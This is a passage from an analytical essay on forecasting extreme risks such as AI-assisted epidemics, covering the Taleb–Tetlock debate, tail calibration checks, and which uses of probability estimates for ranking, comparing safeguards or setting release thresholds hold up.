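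The paper replied to Tetlock and colleagues, who were responding to an earlier article in which Taleb and two co-authors had called the superforecasting research a "masquerade". Tetlock and colleagues answered that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, such as whether a naval clash would cause deaths, and were never meant to estimate extreme risks. Some of those events may be early warnings of something larger. Tetlock and colleagues agreed that forecasts of extreme harm need full distributions instead of single probabilities.

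Tetlock and colleagues also argued that Taleb's preferred approach, taking precautions against risks that could spread through a whole system, depends on unstated probabilities. Someone can invent a disaster story about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, so choosing which stories to act on requires judging which are too unlikely. Taleb and colleagues were not persuaded that better probabilities help in practice, and asked what difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues gave an example more favourable to their case, in which a president learns in autumn 2019 that the chance of a pandemic has risen from 1% to 10%. Estimates of AI uplift are closer to the second example, because the question is often whether a risk has risen fivefold.

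Taleb is right that one threshold is not enough to plan for an epidemic. Forecasters can instead give probabilities for more than 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths, but the probabilities for the higher thresholds are even smaller and therefore harder to check. A single threshold is enough to measure relative uplift if AI makes attacks more likely but not deadlier, because the expected harm then rises in proportion to the probability. It is not enough if AI also helps attackers cause more harm, as in Righetti's scenario with more dangerous viruses.

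Statisticians have developed ways to check forecasts of extremes when there are enough data. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, start from a proof that no proper scoring rule (one under which honesty gives the best expected score) can reliably expose a forecast whose far tail is wrong. Using several such rules together doesn't help. They propose two separate checks:

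- Occurrence: does the outcome exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts say?
- Severity: when it does, are the excesses as large as the forecasts say?

A forecaster can pass one check and fail the other, for example by predicting the right number of floods but underestimating how bad they will be. Allen and colleagues applied the checks to European rainfall, where forecasters have many heavy storms to learn from. The second check uses only cases above the threshold, so it can't be run for deliberate epidemics, which have no such cases.

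### Which uses survive

The estimates are most useful for decisions that depend on how two risks compare, because some errors then cancel. JASON thought models of this kind were best suited to ranking scenarios so that governments can decide where to spend money. If every estimate is ten times too high, the order is still right. But the order can be wrong if the errors differ, for instance because analysts described one scenario more vividly or asked about it in a different format.

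Finding the factor that matters most is also fairly safe. In a model that multiplies its factors, doubling one doubles the result whatever the others are, so an analyst can compare the effects of changing different factors without knowing the true level of risk. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with conditional trees, a method for finding the questions whose answers would change a risk estimate the most. A good question has an uncertain answer, resolves soon, and would lead people to quite different estimates depending on the answer. Forecasters can also build a track record on such questions.

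Safeguards can be compared in a similar way. The experts surveyed in 2025 thought that a package of safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI in one scenario. That share would be the same if all their probabilities were ten times too high. The share is enough to choose between two packages with the same cost, but not to decide whether either is worth buying. In the earlier example of a safeguard that halves the risk of a $1 trillion epidemic, the benefit is $1.5 billion a year if the risk is 0.3% and $7.5 billion if it is 1.5%. A $100 million safeguard is worthwhile in both cases and a $20 billion one in neither, so it matters which forecast is right only if the cost is between $1.5 billion and $7.5 billion.

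Setting a threshold is the least secure use of these estimates. A rule such as "delay the release if the yearly risk exceeds 1%" depends on the absolute level of the estimate, which no feasible record could confirm and which a change of format might move past 1%. Whoever sets the rule must also decide how many false alarms to accept in order to catch more real threats. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with hypothetical curves for ordinary tournament questions. A good forecaster who catches 84% of real threats also raises the alarm in half of the harmless cases, and one who catches 99% raises it in 90% of them. If only one case in 100 is a real threat, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be genuine for the forecaster who catches 84%.

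China's experience with earthquakes shows the harm this can do. JASON describes how the authorities predicted a large earthquake in Haicheng but gave no warning of the 1976 earthquake that killed a quarter of a million people. In the late 1990s, more than 30 widely publicised warnings all proved wrong. The evacuations and lost business were so costly that the government began to penalise inaccurate warnings.

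A developer or government can avoid part of the problem by basing the rule on something measurable, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory task with AI. Choosing the threshold still requires a probability estimate, but everyone can then see whether the model has crossed it. The first result above the threshold should lead to a less disruptive step than delaying the release, such as a larger trial or a second group of reviewers. The release should be delayed only if that step confirms the result.
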